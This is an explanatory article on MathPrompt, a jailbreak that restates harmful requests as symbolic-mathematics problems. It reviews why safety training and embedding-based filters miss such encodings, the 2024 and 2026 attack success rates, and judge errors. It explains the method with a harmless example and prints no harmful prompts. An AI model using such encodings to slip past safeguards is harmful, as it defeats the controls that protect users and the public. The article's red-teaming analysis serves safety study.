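# MathPrompt: jailbreaking language models by encoding requests as symbolic mathematics

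## The idea: a request restated as mathematics

MathPrompt is a technique for getting a large language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. It restates the request as a problem in symbolic mathematics (the notation of sets, equations and logical formulas) and has the model solve it. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics* (Bethany, Bethany and colleagues, September 2024) introduced the technique and reported an average success rate of 73.6% across 13 models.

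It is not obvious why changing the notation should matter, since the underlying request stays the same. The usual explanation starts with how chat models learn to refuse.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This stage, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities: grammar, facts, foreign languages, computer code and mathematics. The model learns to refuse harmful requests mostly in a later stage, safety training. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version in which developers give the model examples of requests that break the rules, each with the reply it should produce.

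A common method at this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If raters consistently prefer a refusal to instructions for picking a neighbour's lock, the model becomes more likely to refuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, call the method well established but add that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. Incompleteness is the weakness relevant to MathPrompt, because raters can only rate answers to requests that somebody thought to give the model.

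In red-teaming, testers deliberately attack a model to find requests that nobody thought of, and developers then train the model to refuse the attacks that worked. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) includes expert red-teaming among its recommended evaluations, along with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. It also warns that such tests may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find, and that the results describe a model's weaknesses only at the time of testing.

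Many deployed systems add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges unsafe. A guard model can stop a harmful answer even when the chat model's training has failed, which is why Bengio and colleagues treat such classifiers as a second layer behind training. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends filtering both requests and answers, using filters that recognise common encodings and structured data as well as plain sentences. It advises against relying on these filters alone, since obfuscation or indirect phrasing often gets past a filter that works on text.

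Refusals depend a good deal on wording, even without any encoding. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, differing only in how openly they stated their aim. Karne gave each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the 647 requests in the bluntest wording and 340 in the most indirect.

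To check whether the model answered indirect requests only because they were milder, Karne had the answers graded against the original requests. The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. For 297 of these, two independent graders both found at least one harmful answer. The softer wording affected whether the model answered far more than it affected what information the model provided. All the requests were in ordinary English, which safety training presumably covers best.

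### Jailbreaks and mismatched generalization

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) defined this more precisely. To get an answer to a request P that the model should refuse, the attacker submits a modified prompt, P′. The attack succeeds if the model's reply is on topic for P, and fails if the reply answers P′ but is unrelated to P. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. They did not score the on-topic answers for quality or accuracy, so their figures measure how often the attacks overcame refusal, not how useful the answers were.

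"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" proposes two reasons why refusal breaks down. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. The second, which matters more for MathPrompt, is mismatched generalization. Pre-training uses a far larger and more varied collection of text than safety training does, so the model acquires abilities that safety training never covers. When a request arrives in a form that only pre-training covered, the model can follow the instruction without refusing.

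Their clearest case was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn it during pre-training, and the researchers thought it unlikely that safety training contained anything so unnatural. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 3% of a set of 32 harmful requests when they were in plain words, and to 34% when they were encoded in Base64. For Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model of the same period, the rates were 0% and 38%. Other attacks before MathPrompt disguised requests using ciphers, ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) and less common languages.

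The results for Claude v1.3 show the same unevenness. Based on evidence in the study, Anthropic appears to have trained the model specifically against harmful role play. Every role-play attack failed, and the model even refused a harmless control request framed as role play. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks succeeded. Training against one form of attack had apparently taught the model to resist that form but did little to protect it against others.

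Wei and colleagues offered mismatched generalization as a hypothesis, and they could support it only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish what goes into their safety training. Their main evidence was that they used the hypothesis to design new attacks, and the attacks worked. This is some support, though an attack can work for reasons other than the one its designer had in mind. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described mismatched generalization as a prominent hypothesis, and the specific reasons for safeguard failures as insufficiently understood.

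More recent work supports the same conclusion but does not settle it. *aiXamine* (2026), which evaluates models only through their outputs, compares current alignment methods to overfitting, in which a system learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. It found a 47-point gap within its jailbreak tests, compared with 13.6 points within its tests of robustness to unfamiliar data. Williams-King and colleagues blame the practice of adding safety to a model that already has its abilities, much as engineers added security to internet routing long after the network was in use. They argue that there will always be more inputs that the model can act on than later training can cover.

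### The paper and its claim

If the mismatched generalization explanation is right, any language that a model reads well but safety training covers poorly could work as a jailbreak. Symbolic mathematics is a natural one to try, because developers have worked hard to make models good at it and a mathematics problem does not look like something a model should refuse.

The five people who tried it were Emet Bethany, Mazal Bethany, Juan Nolazco-Flores, Sumit Jha and Peyman Najafirad, of the University of Texas at San Antonio, Florida International University and Tecnológico de Monterrey. They posted the first version of their paper on 17 September 2024 and a revision on 5 November. They presented it as a poster at the workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

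Bethany and colleagues took their results as a sign that existing safety training does not generalize to mathematically encoded inputs, which extends an argument by Wei and colleagues to a new domain. They called for wider red-teaming to cover every type of input a model accepts. Competing objectives may also contribute to the attack's success, since instruction training rewards a model for solving the problems people set it, and an encoded request is presented as a problem to solve.

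### Why mathematics can carry ordinary meaning

Mathematics disguises a request differently from a cipher. A cipher replaces the characters of a sentence, and reversing the replacement recovers the original words. A mathematical version keeps the meaning of the sentence but not its wording, so it is more like a translation from English into Finnish.

This is possible because much of mathematics isn't specifically about numbers. Set theory deals with collections of any kind of thing, so it can express categories, such as the set of all bicycles or of all towns with a railway station. Algebra studies operations, which are rules for combining things, including whether the order matters (it does for subtraction but not for addition). Logic supplies the terms for stating conditions, such as "and", "or", "not", "if", "for every" and "there is at least one". Together, these can express much of what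 people say in ordinary sentences.

Take somebody who wants a dinner that is vegan and takes under 20 minutes to cook. Let D be the set of all dinners, and for any dinner d let t(d) be its cooking time in minutes. Two smaller sets then capture the two wishes:

V = {d ∈ D : d is vegan}

Q = {d ∈ D : t(d) < 20}

The first line reads "V is the set of those dinners d in D such that d is vegan", and the second defines Q in the same way. The person wants a dinner that belongs to both sets. Mathematicians call the set of these dinners the intersection of V and Q, written V ∩ Q, so the request is to find a member of V ∩ Q.

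A lentil stew that simmers for 40 minutes is in V but not in Q. A cheese omelette is quick enough for Q but is not in V. A chickpea salad that takes ten minutes is in both, so it answers the request. Anyone who knows the notation would accept and reject exactly the same dinners as someone who heard the request in English, so the translation preserves the request's meaning.

### The attack in outline

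MathPrompt applies this kind of translation to requests that a model should refuse. A language model turns the harmful request into an encoded request, a mathematics problem that keeps the original meaning. The target model, whose refusals are being tested, then receives the problem and responds in ordinary language, so its answer needs no decoding.

Because a model does the translation, an attacker doesn't have to formalise each request by hand or know much mathematics. Williams-King and colleagues say that new jailbreaks generally take few resources to create, while defences take substantial effort and often don't work against other attacks. They compare this with software security, where a defender has to worry about every flaw and an attacker may need only one.

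Translation can also go wrong if the first model drops a condition or makes a category less precise. The target model may then solve a problem that no longer contains the request. In the terms of Wei and colleagues, the reply would be on topic for the new prompt but off topic for P, and the attack would have failed even without a refusal.

The more basic requirement is that the target model be skilled at mathematics, because a model that cannot read the problem cannot answer the request inside it. Wei and colleagues saw a similar effect with Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, gave unclear replies to 91% of the requests under the Base64 attack and on-topic answers to only 3%, the same share as when the requests were in plain words. GPT-4 gave no unclear replies and answered about a third of the requests. The weaker model answered fewer because it could not follow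 the encoded text, not because it had better safeguards. GPT-4 had trouble with ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and 62% of its replies to those requests were unclear.

Improving a model's abilities can therefore give it a weakness that a less able model did not have. Wei and colleagues expected this problem to grow as models gained skills, and suggested that a successor to GPT-4 might read ROT13 well enough for attackers to use it. Mathematics fits the pattern closely because it is one of the abilities developers most want to improve. Bengio and colleagues name mathematical reasoning among the main areas of progress up to 2025, and current models handle much more advanced notation than the dinner example uses.

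Mathematical skill is necessary for the attack to work, but not sufficient. A model that can read a formula well enough to answer the request inside it can also, in principle, recognise that request and decline it. Whether it does depends on whether its safety training extends to requests in this form. Wei and colleagues called the goal "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. They applied the same standard to separate filters, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. A guard model with a poor grasp of set notation would have much the same difficulty with a request written as mathematics.

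## The 2024 tests and how firm their numbers are

The average success rate of 73.6% comes from one experiment, in which Bethany and colleagues gave 120 encoded requests to each target model. Plain versions of the same requests almost always failed, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The claims about which models are more vulnerable and how much safety filters help rest on much smaller differences, and the evidence does not support all of them.

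### The experiment

The 120 questions about harmful behaviour came from an earlier research group, which took about 80% of them from existing datasets and a competition and had human experts write the rest. Bethany and colleagues made one encoded version of each question. The target models answered by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next piece of text instead of choosing at random among likely ones. The same request should then always get the same answer, so each success rate is the share of 120 single attempts that succeeded.

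The judge was a classifier from *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test suite for jailbreaks. It is a version of Meta's Llama 2 fine-tuned for this task. To count as a success, an answer had to be unambiguously harmful, more than minimal, and related to the original question. The last condition excludes replies that only solve the mathematics problem.

When asked in plain words, the same questions drew harmful answers about 1% of the time, averaged across the models. So these were questions the models would normally refuse, which isn't always true in this kind of research. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined another study's set of 160 "harmful" questions, which succeeded 31% to 52% of the time with no attack. Some of those questions were harmless, such as one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. The 2024 questions look better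 chosen. But most of them were already public, and developers may have trained their models on them, so new questions in plain words might have succeeded more than 1% of the time.

### The results

The counts and 95% intervals below follow from the percentages that Bethany and colleagues published.

| Target model | Successes out of 120 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 105 | 87.5% | 80–92% |
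| GPT-4o | 102 | 85.0% | 78–90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93 | 77.5% | 69–84% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 91 | 75.8% | 67–83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, filters off | 90 | 75.0% | 67–82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, default filters | 89 | 74.2% | 66–81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, filters off | 88 | 73.3% | 65–80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88 | 73.3% | 65–80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83 | 69.2% | 60–77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81 | 67.5% | 59–75% |
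| GPT-4-0613 | 80 | 66.7% | 58–74% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79 | 65.8% | 57–74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, default filters | 79 | 65.8% | 57–74% |
| **Average** | | **73.6%** | |

The "13 models" are 11 distinct models. Developers can adjust the safety filters on Google's Gemini models, and Bethany and colleagues tested two of these models twice, once with the default filters and once with the filters off. The average is 73.5% when each model is counted once, with default filters, so the double counting barely affects it. Newer models have superseded all 11.

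### How much could be chance

A different set of 120 questions would have given somewhat different rates. For a success rate p measured on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 120, this comes to 0.082, or about 8 percentage points either way. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that this formula can be very inaccurate with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%. The table uses Wilson intervals, which at these rates differ from the simple formula's by only about a percentage point.

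Both methods treat the questions as a random sample from a larger population, an assumption Miller (2024) states in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In practice, people picked these questions from a handful of sources. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) note in *JailbreakBench* that many existing datasets contain duplicated entries, and a set with near-duplicates provides less information than its size suggests. The true margin is therefore probably a bit wider than 8 points.

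This is enough to show that Gemini 1.5 Pro's default filters made no real difference. The attack succeeded on 89 questions with them and on 90 without them.

The result for Gemini 1.5 Flash is less clear, with 79 successes against 88. If the two runs had used separate sets of questions, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in five. But the questions were the same, and Miller recommends comparing models question by question in such cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point with the example of an exam, where a 10-point gap between two candidates means more if both took the same one. Here a filter can only block answers, so it's quite possible that all nine changes went in the same direction, which would happen by chance only about once in 250 times.

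The published totals don't show which questions changed, so this is a guess. Even if the effect is real, the default filters stopped only about one in ten of the answers that would otherwise have counted as successes. Bethany and colleagues' conclusion that the filters had minimal impact seems right.

The 18-point gap between GPT-4o (85.0%) and GPT-4-0613 (66.7%) is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95% interval is roughly 8 to 29 points, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand times. The gap looks more impressive than it is because it was picked out after seeing the results, as the widest of the six between OpenAI's four models, but chance remains an unlikely explanation after allowing for that.

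### Errors by the judge

The margins so far don't allow for mistakes by the classifier that judged the answers. Bethany and colleagues had people check 100 randomly chosen answers, and they agreed with the classifier on 87%. If the other 13% were all harmless answers that the classifier had counted as harmful, the true average would be about 61%, and if they were all harmful answers that it had missed, it would be about 87%. The paper gives only the overall agreement, so either is possible, though a mixture is much more likely.

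Other studies of the same classifier differ on which mistake is more common. Chao and colleagues compared it with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. It agreed with the vote on 78.3%, wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless examples and missed 12.7% of the harmful ones. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found it too lenient. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 answers by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. The classifier missed 21 of these and counted 6 that the researcher had not. Many of the misses were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews.

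Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

(share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

With the error rates from *JailbreakBench*, a reported rate of 73.6% implies a true rate α of about 77%, found by solving 0.873α + 0.268(1 − α) = 0.736. The reported rate is too low even though the judge wrongly flags over a quarter of harmless answers, because most answers are harmful and the judge misses more of them than it wrongly flags harmless ones.

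This is an illustration and shouldn't replace the published figure, because error rates vary with the kind of answer. In the plain-language baseline, the same classifier flagged only about 1% of answers, far below 26.8%, presumably because outright refusals are easy to recognise.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most pessimistic evidence. It compared four automated judges, including this one, with 6,642 human labels. On the outputs of several attacks, the judges did little better than guessing, and their mistakes often inflated success rates. However, the human labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out most of the easy refusals, so the judges would look better on a full set of answers. None of these studies included mathematically encoded requests, so the best evidence on the judge for MathPrompt is still Bethany and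 colleagues' own small check.

Judge errors are a bigger problem for comparisons between models than for the average. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two imaginary systems that an attack defeats exactly half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on both can still report a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other, if it tends to miss harmful answers from the first and to flag harmless answers from the second. Similarly, in the tests by Wan and colleagues, the *HarmBench* classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3, OpenAI's moderation classifier rated it as less vulnerable, and the human labels showed little difference.

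Chance doesn't explain the 18-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613, but the judge might explain part of it. Checking this would take a separate human review for each model. A sample of 100 answers spread over 13 rows has only about eight per row, which is far too few.

### Size and capability

Bethany and colleagues saw no clear correlation between a model's size or claimed capability and its resistance to the attack. They based this on opposite patterns in two developers' models. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4-0613, while Anthropic's more advanced models were less vulnerable than its smaller ones.

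Both patterns are stronger than chance would produce. Among Anthropic's Claude 3 models, the success rate falls as capability rises, from 87.5% for Haiku to 75.8% for Sonnet and 65.8% for Opus. The drop from Sonnet to Opus could be chance if taken alone, but a gap as large as the one between Haiku and Opus would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. No single rule fits both developers, but that doesn't mean capability makes no difference. The results for Google and Meta add little, since the difference between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash could be chance and Meta had only one model in the test.

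The effect of size is even harder to assess, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of these models. *HarmBench* compared models of known size, in six families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Robustness didn't correlate with size within a family, but it differed a lot between families, which suggests that training methods and data influence it more than size does.

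In the MathPrompt tests, attack success rates varied more within each company's models than between the companies. OpenAI's four models averaged 74.2% and Anthropic's four averaged 74.6%, while the rates within each group spanned about 20 percentage points. The similar averages would make sense if neither company had trained its models against mathematical inputs, but that wouldn't explain the spread within each group.

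The Claude 3 results also complicate the idea that skill at mathematics makes a model vulnerable, because the attack worked most often on Haiku, the least capable of the three models. One possible explanation for GPT-4o's high rate is that Bethany and colleagues used it to write the encoded requests, so its own notation may have been unusually easy for it to process.

### Missing comparisons

The experiment compared encoded requests with plain ones, so it can't separate the effect of mathematics from the effect of rewording. Rewording alone can have a large effect, as Karne's tests of indirect phrasing showed. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) later included a useful control that added mathematical notation to a request without otherwise restating it.

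Bethany and colleagues also didn't try any other jailbreak on the same questions and models, so we can't tell from their results whether MathPrompt was better or worse than the alternatives available in 2024. Comparing their success rates with those in other papers doesn't solve this, because papers count successes differently. Many try each request numerous times and record a success if any attempt works. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

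They also showed how much repetition can achieve without a jailbreak. They put each of the 160 questions described earlier to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, in plain words and with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the questions, compared with a published rate of 31% for single attempts. MathPrompt's 73.6% is a single-attempt rate, so comparing it with another attack's best-of-50 rate would make it look weaker than it is.

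### Whether the answers were useful

Under the *HarmBench* criteria used in these tests, an attack succeeds if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the content is wrong. A program that doesn't run can still count. This is a sensible way to test safety training, since otherwise an incompetent model would look safe. The 73.6% therefore measures how often models went along with the request, and nobody checked whether their answers were accurate.

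There is good reason to think that accuracy can suffer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when an attacker jailbreaks it. Harmful answers are hard to grade, so they used questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and made models refuse them. In some tests they simply instructed or trained the model to refuse the topic. In others they reworded harmless problems to sound dangerous, so that the model's existing safety training would block them. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and graded the answers that came back. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

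jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Refusals don't enter into the jailbroken accuracy, so the tax reflects only the quality of the answers that the attack obtained.

Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the MathPrompt tests, normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. Under an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, its accuracy fell by 91%, to about 8%. Some other attacks barely reduced its accuracy. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model would lose. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got past the safety training in over 99% of cases, yet accuracy in that set of tests fell by as much as 26%.

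Nikolić and colleagues didn't test MathPrompt. The largest losses they measured came from attacks that substantially reworded the request, and MathPrompt rewords it more than most, so a considerable loss would not be surprising. But the model that translates a request into mathematics may preserve its meaning better than one that keeps rewriting the request until the attack works.

The effect of a model's capability on the tax is also uncertain. Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as high for Llama 3.1 405B as for the smaller versions. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the tax shrinks in more capable models, but it did not test MathPrompt because all its attacks were fixed templates.

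## Why safety measures missed the encoded requests

To find out why the attack worked, Bethany and colleagues used an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as numbers, to measure how much the encoding changed each request. They found a large change and concluded that it was enough to get requests past safety filters. The change is real, but they never tested a filter of the kind their argument describes. A 2026 retest provides better evidence, though it also did not examine the models' internal workings.

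### The embedding measurement

An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search tool can use embeddings to match "cheap flights" with "low-cost air travel", even though the phrases share no words.

Bethany and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public model that turns a text into 384 numbers. According to Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, it is general-purpose and was trained on more than a billion pairs of texts. It runs five times faster than the project's best model, but its quality is somewhat lower.

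Two numbers can define a direction on a map, and 384 numbers define a direction in a space of 384 dimensions. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings, a and b, by the angle between their directions:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The product a · b multiplies each number in a by the number in the same position in b, then adds up the results. The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), a · b is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), a · b is zero and the directions are perpendicular.

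Bethany and colleagues embedded each of their 120 questions and its encoded version. The average cosine similarity between a question and its encoded version was 0.2705, or an angle of about 74 degrees. They also plotted all the embeddings with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two and is designed to keep close neighbours together. The plain questions and the encoded versions formed separate clusters.

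### How a filter could miss an encoded request

The argument makes most sense for a filter that compares embeddings. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes how to build one. The operator stores the embeddings of known adversarial prompts in a database. The filter embeds each new prompt and flags it if the result's similarity to a stored prompt's embedding exceeds a threshold. The defence in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025) includes the same comparison, but applies it to an abstract version of the request instead of the original wording.

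Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the database contains a harmful question in plain words. A close paraphrase might score 0.9, and the filter would flag it. The encoded version, at around 0.27, would pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch it, but would probably also flag many harmless requests.

Developers do use embeddings in this way. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safeguards to chat systems, uses embedding search in its guardrails process, according to NVIDIA's *Embedding Search Providers*. The toolkit's default embedding model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so the 2024 measurement used a model that real safeguards may rely on.

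Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, measured how well such filters work on ordinary jailbreaks. They collected 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 jailbreaks, and set aside a fifth for testing. Their best filter based on similarity alone gave each new prompt the label of its nearest neighbour in the database. It missed about 12% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other prompts.

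Detectors that fed the embeddings into a trained classifier did better overall, but their results varied greatly with the source of the prompts. One of these detectors missed 22% of the jailbreaks in the original test and 81% in ToxicChat, a separate collection. It missed only 4% in a third collection, which came from the research group that had supplied most of the detector's training data. A detector of the same type with a different embedding model missed 30% in ToxicChat.

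None of these tests included mathematics. But if a detector can miss four out of five jailbreaks in ordinary language because they come from an unfamiliar collection, it could plausibly miss requests in set notation too. The gap between 81% and 30% also shows how much the results depend on the embedding model, and Bethany and colleagues tried only one.

### The missing tests

Bethany and colleagues didn't run any embedding-based filter. The only separate filters in their experiment were Gemini's, which by default block content they rate as having a medium or high probability of being unsafe. Those filters made little difference to the results, but the experiment doesn't show how they work or how they rated the encoded requests.

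A direct test would have taken fairly little work. The researchers could have stored the 120 plain questions in a database, put the encoded requests and a few hundred harmless prompts through the filter, and counted how many of each it flagged at different thresholds.

It isn't obvious how this would have turned out, because a cosine similarity of 0.27 is not necessarily low. Two random directions in 384 dimensions usually have a similarity between −0.1 and 0.1, so by that standard an encoded request is still closer to its plain version than chance would make it. But real embeddings don't spread evenly in all directions. A better baseline would be the similarity between each plain question and the encoded versions of the other 119, which the paper doesn't report. If those mismatched pairs averaged 0.1, the embeddings would still carry a trace of what each request was about, but if they also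 averaged 0.27, the embeddings would carry almost none.

Bethany and colleagues also did not embed any harmless mathematics. The earlier request for a quick vegan dinner means the same thing as its translation into sets, but one is an everyday sentence and the other is mostly symbols, so an embedding model may well place them far apart. If harmless requests and their translations also averaged about 0.27, the score would reflect the change of notation and genre, not hidden intent.

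The same doubt applies to the plot, because a set of short questions and a set of mathematics problems would probably form two clusters whatever their subjects. The clusters could even help a defender, since encoded requests that resemble one another should be easier to catch once a few are in the database. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* recommends this kind of continual updating. Whether it would work here depends on how similar harmless mathematics is to the encoded requests, and the plot doesn't include any harmless mathematics.

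The embedding model, *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, also has a length limit. Its Hugging Face page describes it as an encoder for sentences and short paragraphs, and by default it ignores anything after the first 256 word pieces (words or parts of words). A mathematics problem with several definitions can easily be longer than that. Bethany and colleagues don't mention the limit, so some of their embeddings may represent only the beginning of an encoded request.

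The most serious objection is that the embedding model is not the target model. Bethany and colleagues write that the encoding "fundamentally alters its representation in the LLM's understanding", but all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is a far smaller model that had no part in answering the requests. The target models seem to have recovered the meaning, since almost three quarters of their answers were harmful and related to the original question. A loss of meaning therefore can't fully explain why they didn't refuse.

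### Inside the target model

Researchers can study this more directly by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *HARC* for three other jailbreaks, mainly using two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

Subtracting the average activations for 300 harmless requests from the average for 300 harmful ones gives a direction in the model's activation space at each position where the activations are measured. The direction at the last word piece of the request indicates how strongly the model represents the request as harmful, and the one just after the request indicates whether the model is about to refuse. Earlier researchers had shown that removing this second direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

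Each of the three jailbreaks produced a different pattern in the activations. When the attack gave Llama a persona to play, the harmfulness signal was strong but the refusal signal was weak. When another language model had repeatedly reworded the request, the harmfulness signal was weak but the refusal signal was strong. When the attack disguised the request as computer code, both signals were weak, and the activations looked much like those for a harmless prompt.

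Of the three attacks, code is the closest to mathematics, since both put a request into formal notation. With code, some of the harmfulness signal came back while Llama was writing its answer, though it was weaker than with the other two attacks. This suggests that a model can fail to detect the harm in a disguised request when reading it, then partly detect it while answering. Chua and colleagues think that by then the model is already committed to answering.

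The same thing may happen with MathPrompt, but nobody appears to have published this measurement for mathematical encoding. The two signals also don't fully explain refusals, since Llama answered in the rewording attack even though the refusal signal was active before the answer began.

### The 2026 retest

In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, published in May 2026, Haoyu Zhang, Mohammad Zandsalimy and Shanu Sushmita tested eight models on 159 harmful requests from *HarmBench* and 100 from *JailbreakBench*. Some versions of each request restated it fully as a mathematics problem, while others added mathematical notation but left the original words largely intact. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the responses, and nobody checked its labels by hand.

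Four of the models received both kinds of encoding: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B. Their average attack success rates were:

| Form of the request | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full restatement | 56% | 64% |
| Added notation | 11% | 9% |
| Plain words | 8% | 6% |

Attack success rose sharply only when the original wording was replaced. Adding mathematical notation to that wording had much less effect, which suggests that symbols alone were not enough to confuse the safeguards. This pattern would be expected if the safeguards, whether separate filters or behavior learned in safety training, respond mainly to how a request is worded. A filter that searches for harmful phrases can still find them among added symbols, but a full restatement leaves few for it to detect.

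Added notation affected the models differently, which the averages don't show. On *HarmBench*, it roughly doubled the success rate for three of them, from 13% to 23% for GPT-4o mini and from 4% to about 10% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate fell from 11% to under 2%. The pattern was the same on *JailbreakBench*. The odd formatting may have made Claude more likely to refuse, but full restatement still succeeded against it more than half the time.

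Zhang and colleagues caution that the two kinds of encoding also differed in length, complexity and format, so they can't attribute the whole gap to the depth of the restatement. The instructions accompanying the requests also differed, and no version restated the request at similar length in ordinary English. Karne's tests of indirect wording suggest that this missing comparison could matter a lot. The retest is good evidence that rewording matters, but it doesn't show how much the mathematics adds.

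### Results for newer models

All eight models received the fully restated requests. The table compares attack success rates for the set-theory version, the one closest to the 2024 attack, with the rates for plain requests.

| Model | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, set theory | JailbreakBench, plain | JailbreakBench, set theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 67.3% | 11.0% | 69.0% |
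| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4% | 65.4% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 60.4% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.4% | 59.1% | 3.0% | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 56.6% | 6.0% | 64.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.0% | 44.7% | 12.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5% | 27.7% | 5.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.9% | 24.5% | 6.0% | 44.0% |

The margin of error is about 8 percentage points for the set-theory rates on *HarmBench* and about 10 for those on *JailbreakBench*, not counting mistakes by the judge.

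The attack succeeded much less often against OpenAI's newer models than against its older one. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, the success rate fell by 36 percentage points on one benchmark and 26 on the other. There was no clear change between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, since the differences on both benchmarks could be due to chance.

Part of GPT-5's resistance comes from an OpenAI filter that rejects some requests about biology and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before they reach the model. The filter is probably not the main reason, because GPT-5 mini resisted about as well and Zhang and colleagues mention the filter only for GPT-5.

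A low success rate can also mean that a model didn't understand the problem. Vicuna 13B, an older open-weight model with no explicit safety training, was harder to attack this way than Claude or Gemini, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its weak mathematics. The judge had only two labels, jailbreak and refusal, so it couldn't mark a reply as confused. Weak mathematics is unlikely to explain GPT-5's low success rate, because GPT-5 is far more capable than Vicuna.

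The difference between these rates and those of 2024 doesn't show how much safety has improved, because the questions, the judge and the model that wrote the encodings all changed between the two studies. The questions alone can make a large difference. With the same judge and encoding model, GPT-5's rate was 24 points higher on *JailbreakBench* than on *HarmBench*, and chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 10,000 times.

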